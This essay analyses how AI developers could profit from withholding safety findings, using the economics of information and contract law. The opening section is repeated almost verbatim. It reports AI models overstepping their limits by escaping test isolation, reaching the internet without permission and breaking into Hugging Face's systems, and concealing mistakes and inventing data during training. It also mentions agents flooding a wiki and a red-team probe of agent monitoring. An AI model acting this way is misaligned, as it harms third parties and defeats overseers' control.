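# When AI developers profit from withholding safety findings

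## What is a safety finding, and how can a developer profit by knowing it first?

A safety finding is knowledge about a dangerous ability, an unwanted behaviour, a safeguard weakness or an incident involving an AI system. The system's developer usually has this knowledge first, because it runs the tests and keeps the logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international group of experts for policymakers, lists "what safety problems arose during development" and how models performed on internal tests among the things that developers know and outsiders don't. So for hours or months, the developer knows something that its customers, investors, competitors and government do not, and it may be able to make money from that knowledge.

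The findings that matter most come from frontier developers, the handful of companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them) that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies learn what a model can do from evaluations, structured tests in which staff or outside experts give the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and score the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because testing can miss abilities that better tools and techniques may reveal later. When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, which describes the model's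 evaluations and safeguards. Under SB 53, a system card can serve as the transparency report that the law requires.

### The four kinds of finding

A dangerous-capability result is evidence that a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Ramaswamy reported in *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks Are Underappreciated AI Cybersecurity Bets* that Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 but deemed it "too powerful" for a full public release. The worry was its skill at finding flaws in other people's software.

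An alignment result is evidence about whether a model acts as its developers intend, or about a method for making it do so. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that while training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI saw models try to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and notes that unexpected capabilities and tendencies are often discovered only after release. An alignment result can also be good news, such as a training method that makes models more honest, and a developer might want to withhold that too.

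A safeguard weakness is a flaw in the filters, monitors or access controls around a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. He found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company.

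An incident is harm or loss of control that has already happened. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A single incident can produce findings of every kind. This one showed that the models could and would carry out such an attack, and that the barriers around them were weak. How a company classifies an incident can affect what it publishes, because its security team and its alignment researchers may have quite different publishing habits.

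### From first observation to publication

A finding begins as an odd line in a log or a surprising test score. Someone then has to confirm it, work out what it means, tell whoever is at risk or has a legal right to know, and publish it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives dates for most of these steps. In late May, an internal team noticed AI agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, the company opened a security incident after an outage, but the leaders in charge did not grasp what the earlier observation meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face a few days later. Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and announced its involvement the next day. The full technical report came out on August 26.

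OpenAI held the finding for about eight weeks if measured from the first sign of misbehaving agents, but only one day from when it connected them to the break-in. Both figures are fair readings of the record, so a rule requiring developers to disclose findings "promptly" has to specify when the period starts.

The event itself may be older still. OpenAI published six further cases in September 2026, and Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. Yet OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company observed in the last six months. Perhaps OpenAI noticed some events months after they happened. A company can hardly profit from a finding that sits unread in its logs, so the interval that matters here starts when a person sees it.

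"Disclosed" needs the same care, since a company may have disclosed a finding to one audience and nobody else. It can tell the maker of the flawed product. It can tell a government. Under SB 53, reports of critical safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn of them only through an anonymized yearly summary. It can tell a chosen group of companies, as Anthropic did when it gave some partners early access to Mythos. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* lists Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them. It can also tell the public what happened without saying who it happened to, as with the two cases that companies contributed anonymously to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

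Disclosures vary in detail as much as in audience. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four options for disclosing an outside review of a developer: publish nothing, only the fact that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Saying only that a review took place sounds open but gives readers no basis for judging the company. However, participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and specifics only with trusted technical bodies, because a full description of a danger can help someone cause it.

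### Four ways to gain

In a hypothetical case, a developer has been selling a model for some months when a late evaluation shows that the model can find and exploit flaws in payment software that 100,000 shops use. A different, publicly traded company makes the software. The developer's staff confirm the result in week one, and the developer publishes it at the end of week twelve.

**Sales and fundraising go on as before.** Customers pay the developer $10 million a week for the model. If the developer published the finding, it would have to restrict the model until it had built better safeguards, and would lose half of those sales in the meantime. By staying silent for twelve weeks, it therefore keeps $60 million of revenue. In week eight it also sells a 5% stake to new investors for $2 billion, which values the company at $40 billion. Investors who knew of the finding would value the company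 at $36 billion, making the stake worth $1.8 billion. The buyers therefore overpay by $200 million, and the existing owners gain the same amount. The owners gain this money without anyone producing anything new, a pattern that the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed in 1971.

**A technique stays secret.** Suppose the model's skill comes from an unpublished training method. Competitors would catch up in three months with a detailed account of the method, and in nine without one. If the lead earns $5 million a month, the six extra months are worth $30 million. Companies do value such leads. Fortune (2026) cites a Financial Times report of April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on publishing some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* summarises the same report, in which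 researchers also said the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse. Holding back such work protects sales rather than a technique. The distinction also matters in the payment case, because the developer could warn the public about what its model can do and still keep the training method secret.

**People trade on the knowledge.** News about one company's model moves the shares of others. ShareCompare (2026) reported that the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell by more than 5% on March 27, 2026, after word of an unannounced Anthropic model got out. In the invented case, shares in the payment-software maker fall from $100 to $80 when the finding comes out. An employee of the developer who borrows and sells 10,000 shares beforehand, then buys them back after the fall, makes $200,000. The employee could also use prediction markets,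 which sell event contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Buying 10,000 contracts on "a major payment flaw by June" at 10 cents each would turn $1,000 into $10,000 if each paid a dollar.

**The developer chooses when to publish.** Even one that intends to publish can wait for a good moment. The developer in our example waits until week twelve, when it has a security product ready to sell alongside the warning, and takes $15 million in orders that the warning alone would not have brought. CrowdStrike's share price suggests how much the setting of an announcement can matter. It fell 7% in a day on the March leak about Mythos. When Anthropic presented the model in April, with CrowdStrike as a partner in defending against it, the shares rose 6.2%, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, because CRN reported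 that software and security shares dropped again despite the partnership. The price moves also do not imply that Anthropic timed its announcement for the market.

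## What is a safety finding, and how can a developer profit by knowing it first?

A safety finding is knowledge about a dangerous ability, an unwanted behaviour, a safeguard weakness or an incident involving an AI system. The company that built the system usually has this knowledge first, because it runs the tests and keeps the logs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert survey for policymakers, lists "what safety problems arose during development" and how models performed on internal tests among the information that developers have and outsiders lack. So for hours or months, the developer knows something that its customers, investors, competitors and government do not, and it may be able to profit from that.

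The findings that matter most come from frontier developers, the handful of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These companies learn what a model can do from evaluations, structured tests in which staff or outside experts give the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and score the results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better tools and techniques may later reveal more of them. When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, which describes the model's evaluations and safeguards.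 SB 53 accepts a system card as the transparency report it requires.

### The four kinds of finding

A dangerous-capability result is evidence that a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Ramaswamy reported in *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks Are Underappreciated AI Cybersecurity Bets* that Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 and deemed it "too powerful" for a full public release. The worry was its skill at finding flaws in other people's software.

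An alignment result is evidence about whether a model acts as its developers intend, or about a method for making it do so. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that while training its model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI saw models try to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and notes that surprises of both kinds are often discovered only after release. An alignment result can also be good news, such as a training method that makes models more honest, and a developer might want to keep that to itself too.

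A safeguard weakness is a flaw in the filters, monitors or access controls around a model. David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

An incident is something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A single event can produce findings of every kind, as this one did. It showed that the models were able and inclined to carry out the attack, and that the barriers around them were weak. How a company classifies such an event matters because its security team and its alignment researchers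 may have quite different publication practices.

### From first observation to publication

A finding begins as an odd line in a log or a surprising test score. Someone then has to confirm it, work out what it means, tell whoever is at risk or has a legal right to know, and publish. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives dates for most of these steps. In late May an internal team noticed AI agents leaving messages on a shared system and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5 the company opened a security incident after an outage, but the leaders in charge did not understand what the agents' messages meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face a few days later. Hugging Face reported the intrusion publicly on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and announced its involvement the next day. The full technical report came out on August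 26.

OpenAI held the finding for about eight weeks, counting from the first sign of misbehaving agents, or for one day, counting from the day it connected them to the break-in. Both are fair readings of the record, so a rule requiring prompt disclosure must specify which event starts the count.

The event may be even older. In September 2026, OpenAI published six further cases, the earliest of which Fried and Sabin date to October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behaviour observed in the last six months, so perhaps the company noticed some old events late. A company can hardly profit from a finding in its logs that nobody has read, so the relevant interval starts when a person sees the finding.

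The word "disclosed" needs the same care, since a company may have told only one audience. It can tell the maker of a flawed product, or a government. Under SB 53, reports of critical safety incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn of them only through a yearly summary without names. A company can also tell a chosen group of companies, as Anthropic did when it gave some partners early access to Mythos. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* lists Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them. Or it can tell the public what happened but not at which company, as with the two cases that companies contributed anonymously to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

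Disclosures vary in detail as well as audience. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists four options for an outside review of a developer: publish nothing, publish the fact that the review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report. Stating only that a review took place sounds open but gives readers no basis for judging the company. However, a full description of a danger can help someone cause it, so participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping the specifics for trusted technical bodies.

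### Four ways to gain from the interval

In a hypothetical case, a developer has been selling a model for some months when an evaluation shows that it can find and exploit flaws in payment software that 100,000 shops use. Another company, which is publicly traded, makes the software. The developer's staff confirm the result at the start of week one, and the developer publishes it at the end of week twelve.

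The most obvious gain is that sales and fundraising continue as before. Suppose customers pay the developer $10 million a week for the model. Publishing the finding would force the developer to restrict the model until it had built better safeguards, which would halve those sales, so twelve weeks of silence preserve $60 million of revenue. In week eight, the developer also sells new investors a 5% stake for $2 billion, valuing the company at $40 billion. Investors who knew of the finding would value it at $36 billion, making the stake worth $1.8 billion. The buyers have therefore overpaid by $200 million, and the existing owners gain the same amount. That $200 million is a transfer that creates nothing new, a pattern the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed in 1971.

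Withholding a finding can also protect a technique. Suppose the model owes its skill to an unpublished training method. Competitors would catch up in three months with a detailed account of the method, but would need nine without one. If the lead earns $5 million a month, the six extra months are worth $30 million. Companies do value such leads. Fortune (2026) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month publication delay on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Holding back such results protects sales rather than a technique. The difference matters in the payment case, because the developer could warn the world about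 what its model can do and still keep the training method secret.

Someone who knows a finding first can also profit by trading, because news about one company's model can move other companies' shares. On March 27, 2026, the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each fell by more than 5% after word of Anthropic's unannounced model got out, ShareCompare (2026) reported. In the invented case, shares in the payment-software maker fall from $100 to $80 when the finding comes out. An employee of the developer who borrows and sells 10,000 shares beforehand, then buys them back after the fall, makes $200,000. The employee could also use prediction markets, which sell event contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Buying 10,000 contracts at 10 cents each on a major payment flaw coming to light by June would turn $1,000 into $10,000 if each paid a dollar.

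Finally, a developer that intends to publish can wait until publishing is more profitable. The developer in the example waits until week twelve, when it has a security product ready to sell alongside the warning, and wins $15 million in orders that the warning alone would not have brought. CrowdStrike's share price after the two public appearances of Mythos suggests how much the circumstances of disclosure can matter. The shares fell 7% in one session on the March leak. They rose 6.2% when Anthropic presented the model in April with CrowdStrike as a partner in defending against such attacks, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. The evidence is thin, since CRN reported software and security shares dropping again despite the partnership. The price moves also do not imply that Anthropic chose its date with the market in mind.

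### The company's gain and the employee's

Revenue and a technical lead benefit the company, but a high share price benefits anyone selling shares, which can include staff. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic was working on a deal to let some employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, while also planning to raise more than $20 billion for itself. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* put the staff sale at $5–6 billion, with outside investors as the buyers. Such sales are common among large private technology companies, but while they are under way, the company and its staff would both do better if bad news came later. In the payment case, an employee who sells $1 million of shares at the $40 billion valuation receives $100,000 more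 than the same shares would bring at $36 billion.

When employees trade in other companies' shares or on prediction markets, by contrast, they keep the profit themselves and their employer faces the scandal. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using unpublished company data to make more than $1.2 million on the prediction market Polymarket, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had already dismissed an employee for using confidential information on such markets, according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Neither case is known to involve a safety finding, since the Google charges concern search trends and OpenAI has not described the trades.

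Staff can also lose when a developer withholds findings, because researchers build careers on published work. Analysts at Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI researchers go, suggested to Fortune that DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have made it less appealing to researchers.

### Withholding, repairing and lying

Some delays are meant to give others time to fix a flaw. Security researchers who find one commonly tell the software's maker first and publish later, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. OpenAI has such a policy for flaws it finds in other companies' products. It prefers to report them through private channels and by default avoids public bug trackers. Suppose the payment-software maker hears from the developer on day one and needs six weeks to write a repair and get it to the shops. Publishing the details in week one would help thieves exploit the flaw,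 so silence about them protects the shops for those six weeks. Silence for the next six weeks serves only the developer. If the developer never told the maker, none of the twelve weeks counts as repair time.

The developer profits equally in both halves. Telling the maker privately does not help investors, who would still overpay if the share sale fell in week three, so even a justified delay can be profitable. The developer could narrow this overlap by announcing early that its model has a dangerous ability, without naming the software or giving details until after the repair. OpenAI's September process similarly allows an initial notice before an investigation is complete.

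A developer that says nothing about what its model can do to payment systems is withholding a finding, but it is lying if it tells a bank that its tests found no such ability. A system card that reports an easy test the model failed and omits a hard one it passed falls between the two. The legal difference is large. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US duty to publish alarming behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, whereas SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, use the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals to distinguish controlling who sees risk information from trying to shape how far people believe it. Withholding falls into the first category and most lying into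 the second.

Outsiders can rarely tell why a company kept quiet. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face fallout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said that it had regarded the posts as misalignment much like cases it had already shared, and that there was no clear standard for reporting such things. The company may have kept quiet out of embarrassment or because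 it honestly judged that the episode was nothing new, and only people with access to the internal discussions could say which. Outsiders have a better chance of finding out when the company knew, whom it told, and what it or its staff sold in the meantime.

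## Why can early knowledge pay its holder more than it benefits society?

In the payment example, an employee of the developer makes $200,000 by selling the payment company's shares before the finding comes out, and the buyers lose the same amount. The early knowledge therefore has a private value of $200,000, its worth to the employee. Its social value is its worth to everyone together, which is zero for this trade because the gain and the loss cancel. The employee would still come out $50,000 ahead after spending $150,000 on staff time and computing to learn the result early, but those resources would be used up.

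Hirshleifer's 1971 paper *The Private and Social Value of Information* analyses this gap, starting from a distinction between foreknowledge and discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what will become obvious to everyone anyway, such as next year's weather. Discovery is learning something that would stay hidden unless someone looked for it, such as the properties of an alloy or the millionth digit of pi. In AI, knowing on Monday that a company will announce a dangerous model on Friday is foreknowledge, while working out why a model deceives its users is discovery.

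### An economy where people can only trade

Hirshleifer's simplest model is one of pure exchange, in which the only good is corn and nobody can plant, store or invest it. Everyone has 100 units of corn this year. Next year everyone will have 200 units if the harvest is good, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A good-year claim delivers one unit if the harvest is good and nothing otherwise, and a bad-year claim does the reverse. With the preferences that Hirshleifer assumes, a good-year claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn and a bad-year claim costs 0.5. The bad-year claim costs more, even though it is less likely to deliver, because corn is scarcer in a bad year. Since everyone is alike, nobody wants to trade at these prices.

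Suppose one person secretly learns that the harvest will be good. Her 80 bad-year claims are worthless, but only she knows it, so she sells them for 40 units of today's corn and uses that corn to buy 133 more good-year claims. Next year she eats 333 units instead of 200. The extra 133 come from the people who traded with her.

She can do better still by speculating. She trades everything she owns, worth 200 units of today's corn, for 667 good-year claims at 0.3 each. Once she holds them, she has a strong incentive to announce the news, because the announcement raises their price to 0.5 and the value of her holdings to 333. She can then eat two-thirds more than she otherwise would, both this year and next.

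If everyone hears the news at the same time, good-year claims rise to 0.5 and bad-year claims fall to zero. Everyone still eats the same amount as they would have without the news, because they all started with the same holdings and nobody can grow more. Hirshleifer asks how much such a community should pay an outsider for a perfect forecast and answers, "None at all!" If the informed person spent ten units of corn to get the forecast, she would make a large profit, but the community would have ten fewer units of corn.

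Betting on the date of a product announcement closely resembles this economy. One side wins what the other loses, and the date will become public no matter who wins.

People can also overspend on public information when they disagree. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his own horse would not pay for the race alone, but two such owners would split the cost, each sure of beating the other. AI developers could overspend on a public contest between their models in the same way if each expected its own to win.

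### How early news can destroy insurance

In pure exchange, early news can do harm. Suppose one farmer will have 100 units of corn if it rains and none if it stays dry, while another will have the reverse. Rain and dry weather are equally likely. Each farmer's utility, a measure of how well off he is, equals the square root of his wealth. He is therefore averse to risk, because the first 50 units add more to his utility than the next 50.

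Before anyone knows the weather, the two farmers can agree to split their combined 100 units equally. Each then has 50 units for certain, and a utility of 7.07. But if a reliable forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer who is going to be rich has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of ending up with 100 units (utility 10) or none (utility 0), for an average utility of 5. A certain 25 units would also give a utility of 5, so each farmer would give up as much as half of his certain 50 to delay the forecast until they had agreed.

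Hirshleifer put two limits on this result, and both matter for safety findings. First, the news does harm only if it comes before people have had a chance to insure, and he thought it more realistic that they trade first. Second, in an economy with production, people may gain more by acting on the news than they lose in insurance. Shops that use the flawed payment software might find it hard to insure against theft once the flaw became public, but they could also have the flaw repaired, whereas farmers can't change the weather. So I think lost insurance is a weak reason for secrecy about AI, except where nobody can do anything about the danger.

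### When people can act on the news

Hirshleifer next gives everyone a small investment opportunity. Each person can give up one unit of corn today to get 2.5 units next year, but must choose in advance whether the investment pays out in a good year or a bad one. At the original prices, a claim to 2.5 units in a bad year is worth 1.25 units of today's corn, and a claim to 2.5 units in a good year is worth only 0.75, so everyone invests for a bad year. If the year is good, they have all wasted the unit they gave up.

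A public forecast of a good harvest would prevent that, because prices would change and everyone would invest for the good year instead. Foreknowledge now has social value, but only if it is public. Someone who secretly knows the harvest will be good keeps investing for a bad one, because she can profit by selling the resulting claims for 1.25 to people who don't know they are worthless.

The payment case has the same structure. If the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can write a fix, and the knowledge is worth whatever thieves would have taken. If only a trader learns of it, the trader buys or sells shares, but the shops remain exposed to theft.

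A common reply is that trading spreads the news, because informed people push prices towards their true values and other people use those prices to decide what to produce. Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* describes an ideal market in which prices give firms accurate signals for production and investment decisions. If a secret buyer of good-year claims bids up their price early enough, some farmers will switch their investments before any announcement. People who favour allowing insider trading use this argument as part of their case. Fama and Arthur Laffer also examined information in capital markets in 1971, distinguishing insiders' motives for producing it from outsiders' motives. Hirshleifer thought their analysis partly paralleled his own.

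How far it applies depends on what the person who has to act can learn from a price. The economists Dow and Gorton compare the stock market with a fish market, where a price change directly regulates how people use the fish. They point out that a rise in a company's share price doesn't obviously change its access to new capital. The problem is worse for a safety finding. A falling share price might make the payment company's managers nervous, but their engineers couldn't learn from it which line of code to fix.

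*Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1967), an earlier working paper, draws a firmer practical conclusion than the published article. Hirshleifer suggests that private effort tends to be excessive in discovering information and very likely insufficient in spreading it. Any number of people can benefit from published information, and publishing usually costs little. Hirshleifer even raised the possibility of subsidizing industrial espionage, on the grounds that spies spread knowledge.

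### Who pays for discovery?

Economists had mostly worried that people do too little research. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons for this. Research is risky, and nobody can fully insure against failure without weakening the incentive to succeed. The inventor can capture only part of the value, because using an idea tends to reveal it and staff take it with them when they change jobs. Once an idea exists, any number of people can use it at little extra cost, so charging more than the cost of passing it on prevents some useful applications.

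Arrow's example is a metal that tests show to be heat-resistant. The inventor might charge people who use the metal. But another researcher who hears of the result may then test chemically related metals, and the inventor couldn't collect a fee for that hint under any workable patent system. Arrow therefore expected the shortage to be greatest in basic research, whose results are mainly useful for further research, and he argued that governments or other nonprofit bodies should fund it. Selling the information directly is also difficult, because a buyer can't judge what it is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for free.

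Hirshleifer replied with the case of Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794. The machine separated cotton fibre from seed, and planters copied it widely. Whitney spent years and a lot of money suing them, with little success. On Arrow's account, he is an example of an inventor who captured too little of his invention's value.

But Whitney had another way to make money. He knew before anyone else that cotton was about to become much cheaper to process, so he could have bought land suitable for growing it, shares in warehouses and shipping firms, or sites where new transport routes would meet. He could also have bet against wool. (Hirshleifer's list of things whose prices the gin would change also includes enslaved people.) Suppose Whitney had bought $10,000 of land that tripled in value once planters adopted the machine. He would have made $20,000 without selling a gin or winning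 a lawsuit. He would also have wanted planters to copy the design as fast as possible, because the land would not gain value until they did. Speculation would therefore have rewarded him for publicising his discovery as well as for making it.

Hirshleifer separates an invention's technological effects, which are improvements in what people can produce, from its pecuniary effects, which are shifts of wealth caused by changing prices. An inventor can capture part of the technological gain through a patent and part of the pecuniary gain through speculation. The two gains can differ greatly in size. A minor improvement in locomotives might lead a railway to choose a different route, enriching or ruining thousands of landowners, while a far more useful invention might hardly move any price an inventor can bet on.

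Hirshleifer didn't think anyone could say in general whether speculation solves Arrow's problem. An inventor acting alone may have little money to invest. He also can't bet on the invention by itself, since a war or a bad harvest could move the price of cotton the other way. His profits may be more than enough to pay for the research, or far too small. But Hirshleifer had shown that economists could no longer take underinvestment for granted.

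### May a buyer keep what he has found out to himself?

Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, argued that when knowledge is expensive to acquire, buyers should be allowed to profit from it without disclosing it. Borden (2008), in *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs*, recounts the dispute at the centre of that argument. The mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur spent heavily on aerial surveys in Ontario and found signs of minerals under a piece of farmland. It didn't tell the owners, and paid them $500 for an option to buy the mining rights for $18,000. The deposits turned out to be worth around a billion dollars.

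If the law had required the company to reveal its survey, the owners would have raised the price or kept the land, and nobody would pay for the next survey. Kronman therefore thought that a buyer should be free to keep quiet about socially useful knowledge he acquired through a deliberate search. Knowledge acquired by luck does not need this protection, because people will make chance discoveries whether or not the law rewards them.

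The classic American case is *Laidlaw v. Organ*, an 1817 Supreme Court ruling about tobacco. A British blockade had cut New Orleans off from most of its trade. On the night of February 18, 1815, three men brought word from the British fleet that negotiators had signed a peace treaty. The brother of one of them told a merchant named Hector Organ. Soon after sunrise, Organ agreed to buy 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco from Peter Laidlaw & Co. for about $7,500, with the brother holding a one-third interest in the profits. The firm's representative asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. According to the firm's lawyer, Organ said nothing. A handbill announced the peace at eight o'clock that morning, and the price of tobacco rose by 30 to 50 percent, so Organ's purchase gained roughly $2,300 to $3,800 in value.

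Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Organ had no duty to share the news, since both sides had equal access to the means of learning it. But neither side could "say or do anything tending to impose upon the other". The court sent the case back so that a jury could decide whether Organ had done so.

Kronman saw some social benefit in the deal, because the price Organ paid would help tell farmers what to plant. The legal scholar Robert Birmingham disagreed. Borden reports his point that little time passes between a winter sunrise, around when Organ made the deal, and eight o'clock, when the news became public. Organ's news was foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense, and it only moved money from Laidlaw's side to Organ's. I find this convincing, because Texas Gulf's survey led to a mine that might otherwise not have existed, while news of the peace would have reached New Orleans that morning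 with or without Organ. Giovanni Tuzet's *Mistake in Contract* combines the two tests, so that the law protects knowledge that is both productive and deliberately acquired.

The legal scholar Saul Levmore pointed out that a seller can ask whether the buyer knows of anything that would raise the price, and a buyer who refuses to answer effectively reveals that he does. Levmore concluded that protecting the buyer's investment would sometimes mean letting him lie, which goes well beyond what Marshall allowed. Borden cites a study of 466 cases by Kimberly Krawiec and Kathryn Zeiler, who found that none of the leading theories adequately explained the courts' rulings. Kronman's argument is therefore better read as a view of what the law ought to reward.

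This argument also supports AI developers less than it might seem to, because it is about buyers. Courts have often required the seller of a house to reveal hidden termites, and Kronman accepted this because it would hardly discourage homeowners from learning about their own houses. A developer selling access to a model with a hidden danger is much more like the homeowner than like Texas Gulf. The comparison is imperfect, since a homeowner finds termites by living in the house and a developer has to pay for its tests. Still, the reason for letting Texas Gulf keep quiet was that doing so got the minerals mined, and a developer's silence about its own product has no similar benefit.

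### Three safety findings

Hirshleifer and Arrow can each be right about a different kind of knowledge. The figures below are invented, and the theory gives only the direction of each incentive.

Suppose a dangerous-capability test costs $2 million and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the payment flaw, and that an early repair would save the shops $300 million. The test's expected benefit to society is $30 million. The developer receives none of that, and could lose sales if it finds the flaw. On these incentives alone, it would test too little. Developers do run such tests, so they clearly have other motives, including the fear of being blamed for a disaster.

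Traders can put too much effort into looking for the flaw, even when the company best placed to find it puts in too little. Suppose the first firm to find it could make $6 million by trading on it. Five firms might each spend $1 million looking, since a one-in-five chance at $6 million is worth $1.2 million. Together they would spend $5 million to learn what a single search would have revealed, perhaps a few days later.

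The developer loses sales when it publishes, whereas a trader who has bet against the payment company gains, as Hirshleifer predicted, but only if other investors learn of the flaw. A private warning to the company doesn't move its share price, and neither does a quiet repair, so the trader does best by announcing the flaw publicly before anyone has fixed it. A thief would want the same thing. Whitney's incentive to publicise the cotton gin didn't endanger cotton growers, because thieves couldn't use the invention to steal from them.

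An alignment method, such as training that makes models more honest, resembles the basic research that worried Arrow. Say the method costs $20 million to develop and would spare each of ten developers $10 million in accidents and repairs. Together they would save $100 million, but a developer that pays for the work alone recovers only $10 million, so it doesn't start, and too little research gets done.

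Whether the developer gains from sharing depends on what else the method does. If it only prevents harm, the developer loses little by giving it away and may win some goodwill or find it easier to recruit researchers who want to publish. If it also makes the model more useful to customers, the developer has a stronger reason both to develop it and to keep it secret. Selling the method is difficult because, as Arrow pointed out, a buyer wants to see it before paying. In principle, the developer could take Whitney's other route and buy shares in companies that would benefit from more trustworthy AI. But so many things affect those share prices that the bet would be a poor way to fund research on honesty.

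The economic case for publishing a failed experiment is clear, but the private reward is almost nothing. In *Rewarding Failure*, Guerra, Parisi and Sawicki model a race in which only one of several lines of research can succeed. A firm that reaches a dead end has learned something useful to its remaining rivals, who could rule out that line, but it has no easy way to charge them for the information.

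Suppose there are five possible methods for detecting deception in a model, only one of which works, and each costs $10 million to test. A developer trying them in random order will need three tests on average. If it already knows that one method fails, it will need 2.5 on average, which saves $5 million. Publishing a single failure would save ten competitors $50 million in total. The developer that publishes it gets none of this money and helps its competitors catch up.

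Guerra and colleagues conclude that firms spend too little on research, because they don't count the value of their failures to others, and that firms may also start too late, because each would rather wait and learn from another's failures. Keeping failures as trade secrets reduces the temptation to wait, but then each firm has to discover the same failures for itself. Subsidies for firms that publish their failures, or prizes for the most useful ones, would address that duplication more directly. Guerra and colleagues also cite legal scholar Sean Seymore's proposal for a "null patent", which would use the patent office to circulate failed results.

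In AI safety, the harm from an unpublished failure can go well beyond duplicated research. One developer may find that a widely used monitoring technique misses half of the deceptive answers it is supposed to catch. Its competitors may already be using the technique to decide whether their models are safe to release, and they will keep using it until someone tells them about the problem.

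## Why does silence not give a company away?

A developer that hides a bad result counts on outsiders not to infer anything from its silence. According to a well-known economic argument, that shouldn't work. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that when buyers treat silence as bad news, every seller except the worst does better by disclosing, which economists call unraveling.

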